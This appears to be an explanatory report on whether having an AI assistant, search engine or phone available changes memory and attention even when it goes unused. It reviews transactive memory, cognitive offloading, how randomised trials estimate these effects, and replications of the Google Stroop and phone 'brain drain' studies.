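# How having an AI tool available changes cognition even when it goes unconsulted

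## What it means for an AI tool to be available but unconsulted

An availability effect is a change in a person's thinking caused by having a tool, or expecting to have one, on a task for which the person does not consult it. The tool may be a search engine, a phone or an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. Psychologists have argued about such effects since 2011, when Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published experiments on whether people remember facts less well if they expect to find them again on a computer. The debate now also covers attention, effort, willingness to answer a question at all, and people's opinion of their own knowledge. It is hard to settle, partly because most experiments on AI compare people who are allowed to use a tool with people who are not. That comparison combines the effect of consulting the tool with the effect of having it available.

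Ana, a hypothetical person, is asked what year the Suez Canal opened. In the first of five situations, she has no tool and knows it, because her phone is in a locker and the room has no computer. In the second, an experimenter promises her an assistant for the quiz, and she reads a page about the canal expecting to have it, but the assistant stays off when the quiz begins. In the third, the assistant is open on her screen, and she answers without typing anything into it. In the fourth, the assistant displays "1869" beside the question before she has asked for anything. In the fifth, she types in the question, reads the reply and answers.

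Consultation means putting a question to the tool and seeing its answer, which Ana does only in the last situation. The promised assistant and the open, untouched one are both available but unconsulted. The unasked "1869" belongs in neither group. Strictly, Ana has not consulted the tool, because she asked nothing, but she has seen an answer, and if she now writes 1869, the most likely reason is that she read it. Counting that as an effect of availability would confuse the effect of having the tool with the effect of the information it supplied. Much ordinary software creates this situation by offering suggestions people did not ask for.

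### Why a tool could matter before anyone consults it

Two ideas from psychology predict that an available AI tool would change cognition even when it goes unconsulted. The older is transactive memory, a shared memory system in which each member remembers who or what holds which knowledge. Wegner and his collaborators developed the idea in the 1980s to describe couples. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, compared partners to separate computers that share their storage by each keeping a directory of what the other contains. People first fill in their directories from stereotypes. Later they rely on agreement (whoever pays the bills remembers the bills), on noticing who is better at what, and on knowing who heard a piece of news first. Someone with a good directory doesn't have to memorize what a partner will remember. This happens at encoding,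 when a memory is first formed, so a partner can affect what a person remembers without being asked anything.

Wegner and colleagues tested the idea on 59 dating couples. Some people sat with their own partner, others with a stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences containing items from seven categories such as food, history and television. The experimenters told the pairs they would be tested together and forbade them to discuss the material, but then separated them and had each person write down what they could recall without consulting their partner. People who had studied beside their own partner recalled 18.9 items on average, against 16.3 for people beside strangers. In other pairs, the experimenters assigned each person categories to remember, and the order reversed, with people in real couples recalling 13.7 items and those paired with strangers 18.2. Wegner and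 colleagues suggest that real couples already had an unspoken division of labour, and the imposed one interfered with it.

This is some evidence for directories, but not much. The real couples' advantage was small, and Wegner and colleagues themselves call it not particularly robust. The experiment also had no group that studied alone and expected to be tested alone, so it cannot show the effect of expecting a partner at all. And the real couples, left to themselves, remembered more. Transactive memory predicts that people with a partner remember less of what the partner covers and more of their own share, not simply that they remember less.

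Lewis and Herndon (2011) trace how researchers extended the idea of transactive memory from couples to larger groups, where it means dividing the work of taking in, storing, retrieving and passing on information. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* extends it to machines, on the view that a person who hands memory work to a device forms a transactive memory system with it. The fit is loose, because each partner in a couple is responsible for a share of the information, while an assistant that can answer on nearly any subject leaves its user no obvious share. The user's directory of who knows what might shrink to a single entry. If the theory does apply to AI, the effects could be wider than any between spouses, but that is a guess from the theory, not a finding.

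The other idea is cognitive offloading, using a physical action or an external aid to reduce the mental work that a task demands. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, give the examples of tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and programming a phone to announce an appointment. Someone who has not used the tool has, strictly, offloaded nothing, but the decision whether to offload comes before any use. Risko and Gilbert explain that decision by metacognition, the judging and steering of one's own thinking, such as sensing whether one knows an answer. Ana has to guess whether she will remember the date and how hard she would have to try. With an assistant open beside her, she weighs that against the trouble of asking, even if she ends up answering on her own.

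Experiments on reminders show how people decide whether to use a tool. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people move numbered circles around a screen while remembering that certain circles need special treatment. They earn ten points for each of these circles they remember unaided, or fewer points each if they use reminders. Someone who remembers 55% of them unaided, and all of them with reminders, averages 5.5 points per circle from memory, and so should accept reminders at six points and refuse them at five. On average, people choose reminders more often than this arithmetic justifies. One reason is low confidence. In one experiment, people's confidence predicted how many reminders they set but was unrelated to their actual accuracy. Another reason is dislike of effort, since paying people for good performance reduced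 the excess but didn't eliminate it. Habit also matters, as people whom the experimenters had forced to use one strategy tended to keep using it once they were free to choose.

Whether a tool's availability alone has an effect depends on how people use their own memory once the tool exists. Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, discuss a distinction between duplicative offloading, in which a person keeps a copy in memory as well as in the tool, and substitutive offloading, in which the person relies on the tool's copy alone. If people duplicate, an available tool should change nothing until they use it, but if they substitute, the change starts when they learn the information.

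Dupre and Ball had 320 students learn word pairs. When the first word of a pair appeared later, during another task, students were to press the space bar and type the second word. They did this in two rounds. In the first, some students had on-screen reminders when the words appeared and others did not. Before the second, the experimenters told those who had had reminders that the chance of getting them again was either 100% or 50%. A waiting period followed, with no target words or reminders, during which the experimenters occasionally interrupted to ask students what they were thinking about. Students who had been told 100% reported thinking about the word pairs at roughly 15% of these interruptions, compared with roughly 40% for students who had never had reminders. The statistical evidence for this difference is very strong. Because no one had yet seen a reminder in that round, the result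 is a clear example of a tool changing thought before anyone consults it.

There was no such difference in the first round, though. The experimenters had truthfully promised reminders then too, but the students had not yet experienced them and kept rehearsing. So in this experiment, students stopped rehearsing once they had seen the reminders work, and a promise alone was not enough.

### Splitting the effect of access

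Few studies of AI look inside a waiting period like that. The usual experiment offers a tool to a random half of the participants and compares the averages of the two halves. The result is the access effect, the average difference between people offered a tool and people not offered it, whether or not they use it. It has two parts:

access effect = (share who consult × effect on them) + (share who decline × effect of availability on decliners)

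Decliners are people who have the offer and do not consult the tool. If *p* is the share who consult, *C* the average effect on them and *A* the average effect of availability on decliners, the same thing reads

$$\text{access effect} = pC + (1-p)A$$

The comparison holds as long as people in the no-tool group cannot get the tool some other way. It can also be made between questions instead of between people, which is often more realistic, since a person may look up one date and rely on memory for the next.

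Statisticians call the access effect the intention-to-treat effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting it separately from the effect on the people who used the AI. Researchers generally estimate the second effect by treating the random offer as an "instrumental variable", which means dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in use. If an offer raises the average score by 6 points and 60% of people take it up, the estimated effect of use is 10 points. Imbens and Angrist (1994) showed that, under certain conditions, this ratio is the average effect on people whose use depends on the offer. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), for example, randomly assigns which students may use AI while they learn. It estimates the effect of being allowed to use AI, then uses the ratio to estimate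 the effect of using it.

One of the conditions is the exclusion restriction, which requires that the offer affect people only by changing whether they use the tool. For decliners it means that *A* is zero. Dividing the equation by *p* shows what happens if it is not:

$$\frac{\text{access effect}}{p} = C + \frac{1-p}{p}\,A$$

The ratio equals *C* only if everyone consults the tool or if availability has no effect on people who decline to consult it. Whether it affects them is the question this report examines. A researcher who reports such an estimate has assumed that it does not, usually for good practical reasons and without meaning to take a side, so the estimate cannot serve as evidence for that assumption.

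The assumption that an AI tool has no effect on people who leave it unused is so common that it is easy to miss. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that estimates of the effect of offering a tool are smaller than estimates of the effect of using it because non-adopters "dilute" the effect. That explanation is right if the offer leaves non-adopters unchanged. If having the tool available makes them perform slightly worse, they lower the first estimate by more than dilution would, and if it steadies them, some of the benefit credited to use occurred among people who never used the tool.

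Economists have met the same problem. Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, considers a law that requires teenagers to stay in school until a certain age. Some drop out anyway. The law has not changed their schooling, but they now spend effort on not getting caught, which can lower their earnings. A decliner is in a similar position. Ana leaves the assistant alone, but she may have spent a moment deciding to, or begun to doubt an answer she would otherwise have written straight down. The resulting error can be large. In Jones's rough calculation for college subsidies, it comes from students who would have gone to college anyway and are now better off. Allowing for a 5% fall in their earnings raises the estimated return to college from 22% to 32%.

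A field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba shows how this might matter with AI. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a random set of customer-service agents an assistant that drafts a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat, which the agent can adopt, modify or disregard. Ratings fell among the agents who had the best ratings beforehand. Ni and colleagues attribute the decline to use of the assistant, which seems to have disrupted how these agents worked. But these agents also used it less, and because the factor (1 − *p*)/*p* grows as use becomes rarer, a small effect on non-users would distort the estimate most for this group. Agents can also read a draft and then disregard it, much as Ana might see "1869" and ignore it, so some of the harm could come from drafts that agents saw but did not use. We cannot use the ratio to separate any such harm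 from the harm caused by using the assistant.

Even if the offer had no effect on decliners, *C* would still be difficult to interpret. It is the effect of the offer on people who consult, and the offer may have changed their thinking before they asked anything. Ana might search her memory for twenty seconds with no tool in the room, but for only two seconds with one open before asking it. Her final answer is right, but the score doesn't show that she cut her search short. In Dupre and Ball's study, students who were sure they would get reminders, and did get them, thought about the word pairs far less, but responded correctly to 76% of the target words, against 24% for students without reminders. The scores alone show a large benefit but not the reduction in thinking.

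Comparing only the decliners with the no-tool group can mislead, because the decliners chose not to use the tool and may differ from the no-tool group in other ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the no-tool group averages 50 and the decliners average 60. Having a tool and leaving it alone seems to add 10 points. But if the same decliners would have averaged 65 with no tool on offer, availability lowered their average by 5 points. The comparison shows a 10-point gain only because the decliners would have scored 15 points higher than the no-tool group anyway.

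The other usual comparisons can also mislead. Suppose half the people offered a tool decline to use it. Without the tool, those who consult it would have averaged 35 and those who decline would have averaged 65, for a group average of 50. Consulting the tool raises the first group to 55, but having it available lowers the second to 60. The offered group now averages 57.5, an access effect of 7.5 points. Dividing that by the share who consulted gives 15 points as the effect of use, when the true figure is 20. Both estimates are positive, so neither shows the 5-point loss among those who declined. If the two effects stayed the same but only one person in five consulted the tool, the access effect would be zero, even though the tool raised the scores of those who used it and lowered the scores of those who did not.

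The head start in the example is invented, but there is reason to expect one. Gilbert and colleagues report that people with worse memories set more reminders and that, among people of equal ability, the less confident set more. People who decline the tool are therefore likely to be more able and more confident. A test beforehand can correct for ability, but it does less to correct for confidence, habit or willingness to make an effort, which also influence who declines.

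Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, finds a related weakness across studies of AI and learning. Many of them randomise access to the tool, then group participants by how they used it, for instance into those who asked for explanations and those who asked for finished text. Participants who asked for explanations often learn more, but they may already have been keener to learn. None of the experiments Fan reviews randomised how much of the thinking participants did themselves.

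### Designs that isolate availability

As a remedy for the college example, Jones suggests a second random assignment, to a plain cash gift as large as the subsidy, which would reproduce the side effect of the offer without the offer. The counterpart for AI would be to make a tool available to people but prevent them from consulting it. Researchers have approached this in several ways.

One way to study this is to promise people access to an aid and then withhold it. Nobody can consult the aid, so the results can't be skewed by who chooses not to, and any difference must come from what people expected. In *Offloading Information to an External Store*, Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020) had people write down lists of words. Those who expected to have their lists at the test recalled fewer of the words than those who knew they would not, and recalled more words that had never been on the lists. But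 breaking the promise could lower scores even if memory were unaffected, because people who have just lost an expected aid may be annoyed or thrown, or may have planned to recall the material in a way that needed it. Dupre and Ball acknowledge this problem in their own results. When they withheld the reminders, students who had been sure of them got 15% of the targets right, against 29% for students who had never had any. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, was only 2.78, and Dupre and Ball treat the result as suggestive. Their measurement during the waiting period is better evidence, because the experimenters had not yet broken any promise.

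A sham tool avoids the broken promise. Participants believe that an assistant is switched on, but it does nothing. Neither they nor a no-tool group gets any help, so a difference between the groups must come from the belief. But believing that a machine is helping is not quite the same as knowing that one could ask it something. Believing that it is helping may raise a person's hopes for the result, while knowing that one could ask offers a way to avoid the work. Some participants will also realize that the tool is a sham, and they probably won't be a random sample of the group.

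Experimenters can also randomise the presence of a device, placing the phone on the desk for some people and in another room for others. This is close to daily life and needs no deception. However, a phone is more than a source of answers, and its owner may be thinking of messages. The comparison group is also a problem, because people whose phones are in another room will get them back in an hour, and those who have carried one for years will still expect to be able to look things up. The experiment therefore measures the difference between having the tool now and having it soon. If the expectation of access is what matters, that difference could be close to zero even if living with the tool has a large effect.

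The last approach is to mix in probe questions that everyone must answer unaided, and to compare people who have the tool for the other questions with people who have no tool at all. Since participants don't choose which questions are probes, the researcher gets answers from the whole group and not only from those who decline to use the tool. The weakness is that earlier use of the tool can affect the unaided answers. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues, with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, in which access to a plain GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% and lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. Fan also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In both trials, students had been consulting the tool before the test, so the scores combine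 any effect of availability with the effect of what students learned, or failed to learn, from its answers. Probes placed before the first consultation would avoid this problem, but they would test people before they had learned whether the tool is any good. In Dupre and Ball's experiment, nothing had changed yet at that stage.

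## Whether the tool comes to mind and takes up attention

Dupre and Ball's students thought less about their word pairs once they trusted the reminders. Psychologists have also proposed two ways an available tool could add something to people's thoughts. A hard question may make people think of the tool that could answer it, and a device within reach may use up some of their attention even when they aren't thinking about it. Either would be an availability effect. However, the first did not appear when other researchers repeated the best-known experiments, and the second is close to zero on most kinds of test.

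### Thinking of the internet when a question is hard

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner tested the first proposal in Experiment 1 of their 2011 paper, using a variant of the Stroop task. Words appear on a screen in different colours, and people name each colour as fast as they can. They read the words almost automatically, even though they don't need to, and a word related to something already on their minds slows them down. For example, people who have gone 24 hours without food are slower than well-fed people to name the colour of food words, according to Scientific American's *The Internet Has Become the External Hard Drive for Our Memories*.

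The participants, Harvard undergraduates, answered a block of 16 easy general-knowledge questions and a block of 16 hard ones, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They got 98% of the easy questions right and 47% of the hard ones. After each block they did the colour task, pressing one key for red words and another for blue words. Eight of the words related to computers and search engines, such as Google and modem, and 16 did not, such as Target and piano. The students also had to hold a six-digit number in memory, which should make it harder to ignore the words' meanings.

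Students were slower to name the colour of computer words than of other words after both hard and easy questions. The claim that *not knowing* brings the internet to mind therefore depends on whether the slowing was greater after hard questions. Sparrow and colleagues reported this difference when comparing Google and Yahoo with the brand names Target and Nike, and concluded that failing to know an answer primes people to search for it.

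Sparrow and colleagues varied how hard the questions were, not whether the students had a computer to search with. The students had nothing to look up during the colour task, so consultation can't explain the result. But even a solid result would show only that hard questions make regular internet users think of the internet, not that having it within reach makes a difference. Naming a colour a fraction of a second late is also not much of a loss in itself.

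### Two attempts to repeat the experiment

In 2018, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, reported attempts to repeat 21 experiments from those two journals. When a paper had several experiments, they generally repeated the first one with a statistically significant effect, which here was the colour task. They compared computer words with other words after hard questions. In the original data, that difference corresponds to a correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum. Camerer and colleagues got 0.11 with 104 people. When they recruited more, for a total of 234, the correlation fell to 0.05, well within what chance would produce (p = 0.45).

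By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.05 in 234 people is compatible with a true value from about −0.08 to 0.18. An effect as large as the original is therefore very unlikely, but one nearly half that size is just possible. Camerer and colleagues had aimed for a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Their actual chance was about 81%, because the 2011 paper reported a sample of 46 people, which its authors later corrected to 69.

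The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) reports that eight of the project's 21 replications failed, including this one. Researchers who bet on the outcomes beforehand had given the colour-task result about an even chance of replicating.

The replication by Camerer and colleagues failed even though the comparison they chose, if anything, favored the original claim. Computer words might slow people down for unrelated reasons, such as being rarer than words like "table" and taking longer to read, so the replication could have succeeded even if hard questions hadn't brought anything to mind.

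Sparrow objected that the replication had changed the procedure. The replication team had rebuilt the task from the published description because the original authors did not answer their requests for materials. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, summarizes Sparrow's published reply. In the original, students got a new six-digit number before every word, whereas in the replication they kept one number in mind for a whole block and saw the same words repeatedly. Sparrow also considered the computer words obsolete, since the original data dated from 2006, and would have used words about phones instead.

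These complaints are reasonable, but it is hard to say how much they explain. Camerer and colleagues reran their analysis on only the first 24 colour trials, which removes most of the extra repetition, and still found no effect. They thought it implausible that the change to the six-digit number mattered, but could not rule it out. The rationale for the number comes from earlier research on suppressed thoughts, in which people trying not to think of a particular word were slowest to name its colour when they were also under mental load. But those people had been instructed to suppress the word, and as Hesselmann notes, we may learn little from them about people who have no such instructions.

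Hesselmann then ran the experiment again with the objections in mind. He used a new number before each word and showed each word only once. He also replaced the old computer words with German ones such as WLAN, Wikipedia and WhatsApp, after checking with 31 other people that the words made them think of the internet. He tested 117 people, mostly students and their friends and families, and analysed the 89 aged 44 or younger. The age limit was not in his registered plan, but he added it because the original participants were all undergraduates.

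This time the test compared how much computer words slowed people after hard and easy questions, which is the comparison that matters for the claim. Computer words did not slow people more after hard questions. After easy questions, people took an average of 901 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 830 to other words. After hard questions, they took 821 and 825. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, and about nine times as likely when Hesselmann included the older participants again.

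The details of those averages are mostly noise, since the effect changes direction when a few extreme responses are removed. The gap between computer words and other words was 75 milliseconds smaller after hard questions, the opposite of the prediction. When Hesselmann dropped unusually slow and fast responses, the gap was 19 milliseconds larger after hard questions, as predicted. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Hesselmann says that his study gives no definite answer and that the original design may be a poor starting point for further work.

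At the end of his study, he asked participants what they normally do when they face a hard general-knowledge question. Of the 78 who answered, 57 said they look it up on the internet. If people think of a tool because they are used to relying on it, a hard question should most readily bring the internet to mind for these 57, but they showed no more sign of this than the rest.

Hesselmann also found problems in the original analysis. The 2011 paper compares Google and Yahoo with Target and Nike but does not explain why it uses only these four of the 24 words. Each student saw each word only once per block, so a student's reaction time for each word in a block rests on a single key press. If the researchers picked the four words after seeing the data, they may have picked a chance difference. The paper's supplement reports an even stronger result for the remaining words. Hesselmann finds this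 difficult to reconcile with the published averages, and only the original data could resolve the discrepancy.

This experiment therefore gives little reason to believe in the effect, though there is no strong reason to rule out something like it. People obviously sometimes think of searching when they don't know something, but it is doubtful that they do so automatically, and strongly enough to interfere with an unrelated task.

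Both replications repeated only the 2011 paper's first experiment, not the memory experiments for which it is better known. A feature in Nature reports that Adrian Ward, a psychologist who studied with Wegner, remains convinced by the paper. It also quotes Hesselmann as saying that such effects are plausible but need "a higher standard" of research. These positions are compatible, because the idea that people remember less of what they expect to find again does not depend on whether the word "Google" slows them down.

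### A phone on the desk

In the second proposal, the tool can take up attention without coming to mind. Ward, Duke and colleagues point out in *Brain Drain* (2017) that some things attract attention automatically, as when people notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. They argue that a phone matters to its owner so often that it attracts attention in the same way. When the phone isn't useful for the task at hand, its owner has to resist attending to it, which takes up some of the same limited capacity that the task requires. Performance can therefore suffer even if the owner never consciously thinks about the phone.

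Some evidence already suggested that phones could distract people who weren't using them. *Smartphones and Cognition* (Wilmer, Sherman and Chein, 2017) reviews an experiment by Thornton and colleagues in which the experimenter left either a cell phone or a notebook on the participant's desk, as if by accident. People with the phone in front of them did worse than those with the notebook on the harder parts of two attention tests, but about as well on the easier parts. A follow-up with participants' own phones gave similar results. If phones distract people because they are a source of answers, it is odd that a stranger's phone had this effect, since participants could hardly have used it to look anything up.

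In their first experiment, Ward and colleagues randomly assigned 520 undergraduates to leave their own phones in another room, keep them in a pocket or bag, or put them face down on the desk. All the phones were on silent. Participants then took a working memory test, in which they solved arithmetic problems while keeping track of a series of letters, and a reasoning test, in which they chose the piece that completed a visual pattern.

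People with phones on the desk did worse on tests of working memory and reasoning than people with phones in another room. Those with phones in a pocket or bag scored in between and did not differ clearly from either group. The effect was small, with the phone's location accounting for about 1.4% of the variance in working-memory scores and 1.5% in reasoning scores, after allowing for the other factor in the analysis. Wherever the phone was, the most common answer to how often people had thought about it was "not at all". About three-quarters said its location had not affected their performance.

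Ward and colleagues take these answers as support for a harm that people don't notice. The answers fit their theory, but people gave them after the tests and had to remember passing thoughts. Dupre and Ball's interruptions are a better way to find out what someone is thinking. The groups also differed slightly in their instructions, as well as in where the phone was. The experimenters told people in the desk group to bring the phone in "for use in a later study", which might have given them something to wonder about.

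In the second experiment, with 275 undergraduates, Ward and colleagues repeated the three locations and also had half the participants switch their phones off. People with phones on the desk, this time face up, again scored lower on the working-memory test than those with phones in another room. Switching the phone off made no detectable difference, so the effect, if it is real, doesn't come from messages arriving during the test. The phone's location also had no effect on a test of sustained attention, in which people responded to some signals and held back on others. Ward and colleagues had predicted this because they think people can stay focused despite the phone, but that doing so uses some of their mental capacity.

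They also asked people how much they depended on their phones, for example to get through a normal day. The phone's location had the strongest effect on people who depended on their phones most, and no clear effect on those who depended on them little. This pattern would be expected if the phone's importance to its owner caused the effect, but the questionnaire was exploratory and the statistical evidence for the pattern was modest (p = 0.04). The effect did not vary in this way with emotional attachment to the phone.

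### Replications and pooled results

Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022), in *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect*, repeated the second experiment with a preregistered plan. They used the same three phone locations, the same on and off conditions, and the same two tests. The phone's location made no difference to scores on either test. FORRT's *Brain Drain*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the study, but these appear to be the preprint and published article of this one project, so they should count as one.

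One failed replication can't settle this question, particularly if the effect is small. Three teams have pooled larger numbers of studies, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

Hartanto, Lua and colleagues, in *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions*, combined 166 results from 33 studies with 4,368 participants and found essentially no effect. The average difference in performance with a phone present was −0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.01). On a test scaled like an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that is a loss of about a third of a point, and the most pessimistic end of the interval is a loss of about one point. They found no difference in the effect by demographic group, phone dependence, or how researchers had manipulated the phone's presence or measured performance.

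Parry (2024), in *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, ran six separate analyses by mental function, covering 56 effects and 7,093 participants. Parry found a significant negative effect only on working memory. Ward and colleagues had also predicted harm to reasoning. Parry told Scientific American that the effect was somewhere between massive and meaningless, and smaller than earlier research had suggested. Ward said the analysis reinforced the idea that phones interfere with working memory more than with other functions.

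Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the brain drain effect really exist?*, reached the most negative conclusion. Across 22 studies and 43 effects, they found a significant overall harm from smartphone "use and presence". Reading messages during a test counts as use, and it would be surprising if that did not hurt performance. Because the figure combines use with presence, we can't infer from it what an untouched phone does, just as we can't infer from an access effect what happens to decliners.

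The remaining two analyses, by Parry and by Hartanto and colleagues, disagree less than they seem to. If a phone affects working memory slightly and other functions not at all, an average across all functions will be close to zero, and only a separate analysis of working memory will show an effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hartanto and colleagues checked and found that the way of measuring performance didn't matter. But such checks divide the data into smaller groups, so they can easily miss a difference between a small effect and none.

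The working-memory result could also be a fluke. With six independent analyses and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold is about 26%. But Ward and colleagues had predicted effects on two functions, one of which was working memory, so Parry did not find this result just by looking for anything that stood out.

The studies behind these averages are mostly too small, and Parry notes that they differ substantially in method and generally have poor statistical power. In one 44-person experiment listed in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, people with a cell phone present scored slightly higher on sentence comprehension, 100.5 against 98.2. A difference like that is common by chance in groups of this size. If the 44 were split evenly into two groups, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were nearly nine-tenths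 of a standard deviation, far more than anyone now expects from an idle phone.

Low power also makes publication bias worse. When studies are small, a modest true effect reaches statistical significance mainly in those that happen to overestimate it. If journals prefer significant results, published studies will overstate the effect on average. In the wider project that included the colour task, Camerer and colleagues found that even the effects that replicated were on average about three-quarters of their original size. The same bias in the phone literature would make the pooled estimates overstate the harm. This could account for some of Parry's working-memory effect, but it could not easily explain why Hartanto and colleagues found so little.

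The effect may still be larger for some people or in some places. Böttger and colleagues found that results differed by the region where studies took place. That difference is hard to interpret, because regions could differ in many ways, including how people use their phones and how laboratories run their experiments. Averaged over the people and tasks studied, though, the effect of an untouched phone on most mental functions is very small or absent. A slight effect on working memory remains possible.

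### From phones to AI assistants

All of these experiments concern the internet or phones, so applying them to AI assistants is an inference. The most obvious difference is that a phone also brings messages. An assistant usually produces nothing until its user asks, so it might distract less. An assistant that is running a long task in the background and will announce when it finishes is more like a phone whose user is expecting a message.

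Switching phones off in Ward and colleagues' second experiment prevented interruptions during the test, but people could still think about messages piling up. A switched-off phone is also a poor source of answers, so if it still affects people, the information it could supply is probably not the reason. Ward and colleagues report that other measures of dependence, including how many texts people sent each day, gave results similar to their questionnaire. This also suggests that the phone's social uses may explain at least part of the effect. None of their comparisons separates those uses from the phone's use as a reference tool.

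Ward and colleagues' theory also fits a phone better than an assistant that a person may consult. They expect something to take up attention when it is often important to a person but of no use for the present task, because the person has to resist attending to it. This is true of a phone during a laboratory test, but the assistant could help with the question on the screen. Ana doesn't need to keep her mind off it, so any attention it takes up probably goes to deciding whether to use it rather than to holding back an impulse. The theory applies better when the assistant is in view but off limits, for example during an exam on a laptop with the assistant's icon still showing.

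The other proposal, that hard questions bring the tool to mind, might seem more promising for AI than it was for search engines, because an assistant can attempt almost any question, including many that nobody would type into a search box. In the Nature feature, the memory researcher Elizabeth Marsh calls ChatGPT "another level of technology", quite different from asking Google for the capital of Madagascar. Her comparison concerns what people can do with the two tools and isn't evidence about what they think of when they are stuck. The failed replications aren't much evidence either. Hesselmann's 2019 list of internet words includes Spotify and Firefox but no AI assistant, and those words might not catch the attention of someone who now turns to a chatbot first.

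A direct test would randomise whether people have an assistant open and compare their performance before any of them consults it. The comparison group would need something equally noticeable on the screen, such as a calculator or a notes window, because any extra window might distract. Everyone's phone would have to be elsewhere. Telling half the people with the assistant that they may use it, and the other half that they may not, would show separately how much performance suffers from resisting it and from deciding whether to use it. Allowing use brings back the problem of people who decline it, unless performance is measured during a part of the task where the assistant couldn't help.

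Such an experiment would need many more participants than most of the phone experiments had. If an open assistant lowered performance by a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Ward and colleagues had about 170 per group in the larger of their two experiments.

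## Memory for material that is expected to stay accessible

An available tool could also change what people learn. If Ana reads about the Suez Canal expecting to have an AI assistant later, she may try less hard to remember the date. Psychologists use the term "Google effect" for the claim that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up. The evidence begins with the other three experiments in Sparrow, Liu and Wegner's 2011 paper.

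### The saved and erased statements

In Experiment 2, 60 students read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed each one into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and the other half believed the computer would erase it. The experimenters also told half the students in each group to try to remember the statements. Everyone then wrote down as many as they could. Students who thought the statements had been erased recalled about three in ten, and those who thought the computer had saved them recalled about two in ten. Telling students to remember made no detectable difference.

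In Experiment 3, 28 students typed statements, and after each one the computer reported that it had saved the entry, saved it in a named folder, or erased it. Each student saw a mix of these messages. Students later saw the statements again, some with a detail altered, and judged whether each was exactly what they had read. They were correct for 93% of the erased statements, 88% of the saved ones and 85% of those saved in a named folder.

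Experiment 4 had 34 participants, according to *Sparrow (2011)*, a teaching page from tis.today. This time the computer reported saving every statement, each in one of six folders with forgettable names such as INFO. Students recalled 23% of the statements, but when given part of a statement and asked for its folder, they named the right one 49% of the time. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people remember where to find information better than they remember the information itself.

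Nobody reopened a saved statement in any of these experiments, so they test the effect of availability unusually directly. But they test something narrower than the name "Google effect" suggests. As The Psychologist pointed out, the study did not involve the internet, and writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had similar results. Students also remembered the "erased" facts better, even though they could have looked most of them up again after the session. Their memory seems to have depended on whether they expected to have the saved record, rather than on whether they could find the facts elsewhere.

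In *Internet use, users, and cognition*, Nagam (2023) repeated the comparison with 20 middle-school students, who read 30 statements labelled "Will Be Saved" or "Will Be Erased". Again, nobody reopened the saved ones. Students told to remember the statements recalled 15% of the saved ones and 24% of the erased ones. The others recalled 13% of the saved and 26% of the erased. The pattern matches the 2011 result, but the support is weak because the differences are significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts just the differences in the predicted direction.

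In both Nagam's study and Experiment 3, each participant saw both kinds of statement, so they could have moved effort from the saved ones to the erased ones. If they did, the difference in memory between the two includes a gain on the erased statements as well as a loss on the saved ones, and we can't tell how much of it comes from the loss.

### Trust in the saved copy

Schooler and Storm (2021) found that the effect depends on whether people have reason to trust the computer. Before the main task, some participants had a practice phase in which saving worked. The Hechinger Report describes this phase as a quiz in which participants could consult the trivia they had saved in a file. These participants later remembered fewer of the saved statements than of the deleted ones. Participants whose practice phase showed saving to be unreliable had no such difference. In a second experiment with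 reliable saving, the researchers found the effect again across ten trivia topics. Participants had reopened saved material during practice but relied on their own memory in the main test.

This agrees with Dupre and Ball's finding that students kept rehearsing until they had seen the reminders work. It also makes the effects of consultation and availability harder to separate. People learn to trust a tool mostly by consulting it, so how they study with the tool closed may depend on their earlier use of it. The result is still an availability effect, but it may not appear in people who have never used the tool.

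It is less clear why students in 2011 showed the effect without any practice. After years of saving files successfully, they may already have trusted that saved material would stay available. The original result may also have been partly due to chance, as sometimes happens in small studies. The effect has now replicated under conditions that make sense, while the colour task result has not.

Schools create a similar situation when they announce an open-book exam. Agarwal and Roediger reported in 2011 that students who expected an open-book test did worse on a delayed closed-book one. If students in a study like this take the promised open-book test first, though, their later score reflects a second look at the material as well as how they studied beforehand.

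### Whether people simply try less hard

The most obvious explanation is that people put less effort into memorising a list they expect to have at the test. Kelly and Risko (2022), in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, tested this with 90 people and then with another 110. Participants typed out four lists of 20 words, moving on to the next word whenever they liked. They could see what they had typed during the tests on the first three lists. Nobody could see it during the fourth test, but only half of them knew this before they began to study that list.

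Expecting access to the fourth list greatly reduced recall, even though nobody reopened the list. People who still expected access recalled 24% of its words, while those who knew they would not have it recalled 47%. In the second experiment, the figures were 26% and 43%.

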